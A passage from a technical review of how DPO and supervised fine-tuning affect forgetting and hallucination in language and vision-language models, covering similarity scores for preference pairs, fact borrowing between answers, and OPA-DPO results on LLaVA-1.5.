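Ren and Sutherland tested this on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference examples and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, almost every answer became less likely, including the chosen one and paraphrases of it. The exception was the model's most probable continuation, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than SFT raised that of the chosen answers (−130 to −90). If the most probable continuation is a confabulation, long training with unsuitable pairs will make the model more likely to produce it.

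They suggest running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO starts lowering their probability. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the standard recipe in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs of it. Claude preferred them in 47% and 60%. Both judged general quality, so the answers may have improved without becoming more accurate.

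Later papers also trace the effect to the push on rejected answers, but they propose different remedies. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy rather than to preference training itself.

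Rejected answers can also be too close to the chosen ones. Razin and colleagues explain why training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes". When the model trains on one such pair, the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at a rate that depends on

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

where $W_z$ is the vector the model uses to score token $z$. "No" and "Never" have much of their meaning in common, and the subtraction removes the common part. What remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

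For longer answers they add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, giving $H_w$ for the chosen and $H_l$ for the rejected, and compute a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The higher the score, the more the chosen answer's probability should drop. On subsets of a public preference dataset, the ranking by this score matched the ranking by actual drop in probability for every model tested. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop.

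Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it by DPO to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The training was meant to teach only refusal, but the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. These pairs were on-policy, so training on the model's own text doesn't prevent this failure if the two answers are too similar. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further.

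A rejected answer is therefore useful when the model might well give it and it differs clearly from the chosen answer. In factual pairs, the two answers are often too similar. The refusals in this experiment were about safety, so it is worth testing whether pairs of similar "I don't know" answers damage abstention in the same way.

### How SFT lends facts between answers

SFT doesn't try to lower the probability of any particular answer, but Ren and Sutherland found that learning one answer also raises the probability of similar ones. For most of these, the rise was temporary. But answers to other questions in the training set, which the model also learned directly, kept becoming more likely as replies to the wrong question throughout training. A model asked question A might therefore reply with a fact it learned for question B.

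They offer this as a possible cause of some hallucinations, and the later *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) still treats it as a hypothesis. The experiment measured probabilities, not false statements. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) has more direct evidence. About 72% of the hallucinated phrases marked in fine-tuned models' answers also appeared in the fine-tuning data. Common phrases would appear there by chance, so four evaluators read the matching examples to see where the phrases came from. In one case, the model had reworded a training answer about the Northern Lights to answer a different request about them.

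More SFT on correct answers lowers the probability of a borrowed fact only indirectly. Preference training can lower it directly, provided that the model itself wrote the rejected answer and made that mistake in it. This is probably the best argument for the preference objective.

### The same objective, different text

The source of the training text seems to explain nearly all of the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods, which differed in whether they used on-policy text (text the model generates itself) and whether they trained the model against wrong answers. They traced reinforcement learning's advantage to the on-policy text. A paper from about the same time had attributed it to training against wrong answers.

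They also found a good predictor of forgetting, which is how far training moves the model on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models and 96% in their small image classifier. In the classifier, they could work out which correct labels required the least change, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues added to SFT limits a similar kind of drift. However, forgetting is only one cause of confabulation, and TruthfulQA was one of six benchmarks that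 Shenfeld and colleagues used to measure forgetting in language models.

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this on confabulation itself. Their method, OPA-DPO, runs SFT on corrected versions of an image model's own descriptions before DPO. DPO's gradient shows why the SFT stage could matter. Suppose the model gives a corrected description a log-probability of −200 and early training raises it to −150. With $\beta=0.1$ and the rejected answer unchanged, $m$ is 5, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. The pair now has little effect on DPO training, even though the model would still practically never write the corrected description. The SFT loss has no such weight, so it keeps raising that description's probability.

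The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, with the same 4,800 examples in every trained version.

| Training | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination rate | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| SFT only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

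On the 7B model, SFT and DPO each removed about a third of the hallucinations. On the 13B model, SFT removed more than DPO. SFT also made the descriptions more complete, while DPO made them less complete.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO depends on on-policy data. The 13B results support this, since DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 4.3 points on its own and by 8.6 after SFT. On the 7B model, the reductions were 12.1 and 11.6 points, so the effects of SFT and DPO were roughly additive. DPO alone reduced hallucinations on that model while barely changing the probability of the corrected descriptions. Most of that gain probably came from making the model's own errors less probable, since they were likely answers before training. This would also fit the loss of coverage, because the model would have learned to leave out errors but not what to write in their place.

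DPO changed the 7B model much less than SFT did for the same reduction in confabulation. The average divergence from the original model, measured on 200 corrected descriptions, was 0.039 after DPO and 0.276 after SFT. If models forget more as they move further from the original, DPO should have done less damage to other abilities. But SFT ran at 20 times DPO's learning rate, so the choice of loss may not explain the difference in divergence.

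This method also adds two terms to the plain DPO loss. One contrasts the picture with a partly masked copy, and the other keeps the chosen answer from losing probability. Without these terms, 15% of the 7B model's descriptions fell into repetition and never ended, compared with 0.6% with them. One would expect such loops from the squeezing effect, and they resemble the overrunning that DPO produced in code completion.

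### What remains for the objective

The source and choice of text explain most of the difference in forgetting and a large part of the difference in confabulation. In *FLAME*'s pilot, the best and worst models both used DPO, and in Gupta and Gupta's comparison of nine recipes, most of SFT's gain came from the choice of examples. No experiment shows exactly how much is due to the text and how much to the objective, because none has trained models with both objectives on both sources of text and then counted the false claims they write.

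The preference objective adds the information in the rejected answer. In code completion, where a stronger model invented the errors, adding the preference term to SFT improved results by a point or less. With images, where the rejected descriptions were the model's own, running DPO after SFT on the same examples cut the hallucination rate by 40% to 50%, but also lowered coverage by 5 or 6 points. For a developer who already has good answers to imitate, a preference stage is worth adding if the rejected answers contain mistakes the model itself makes and the loss also keeps the chosen answers likely.
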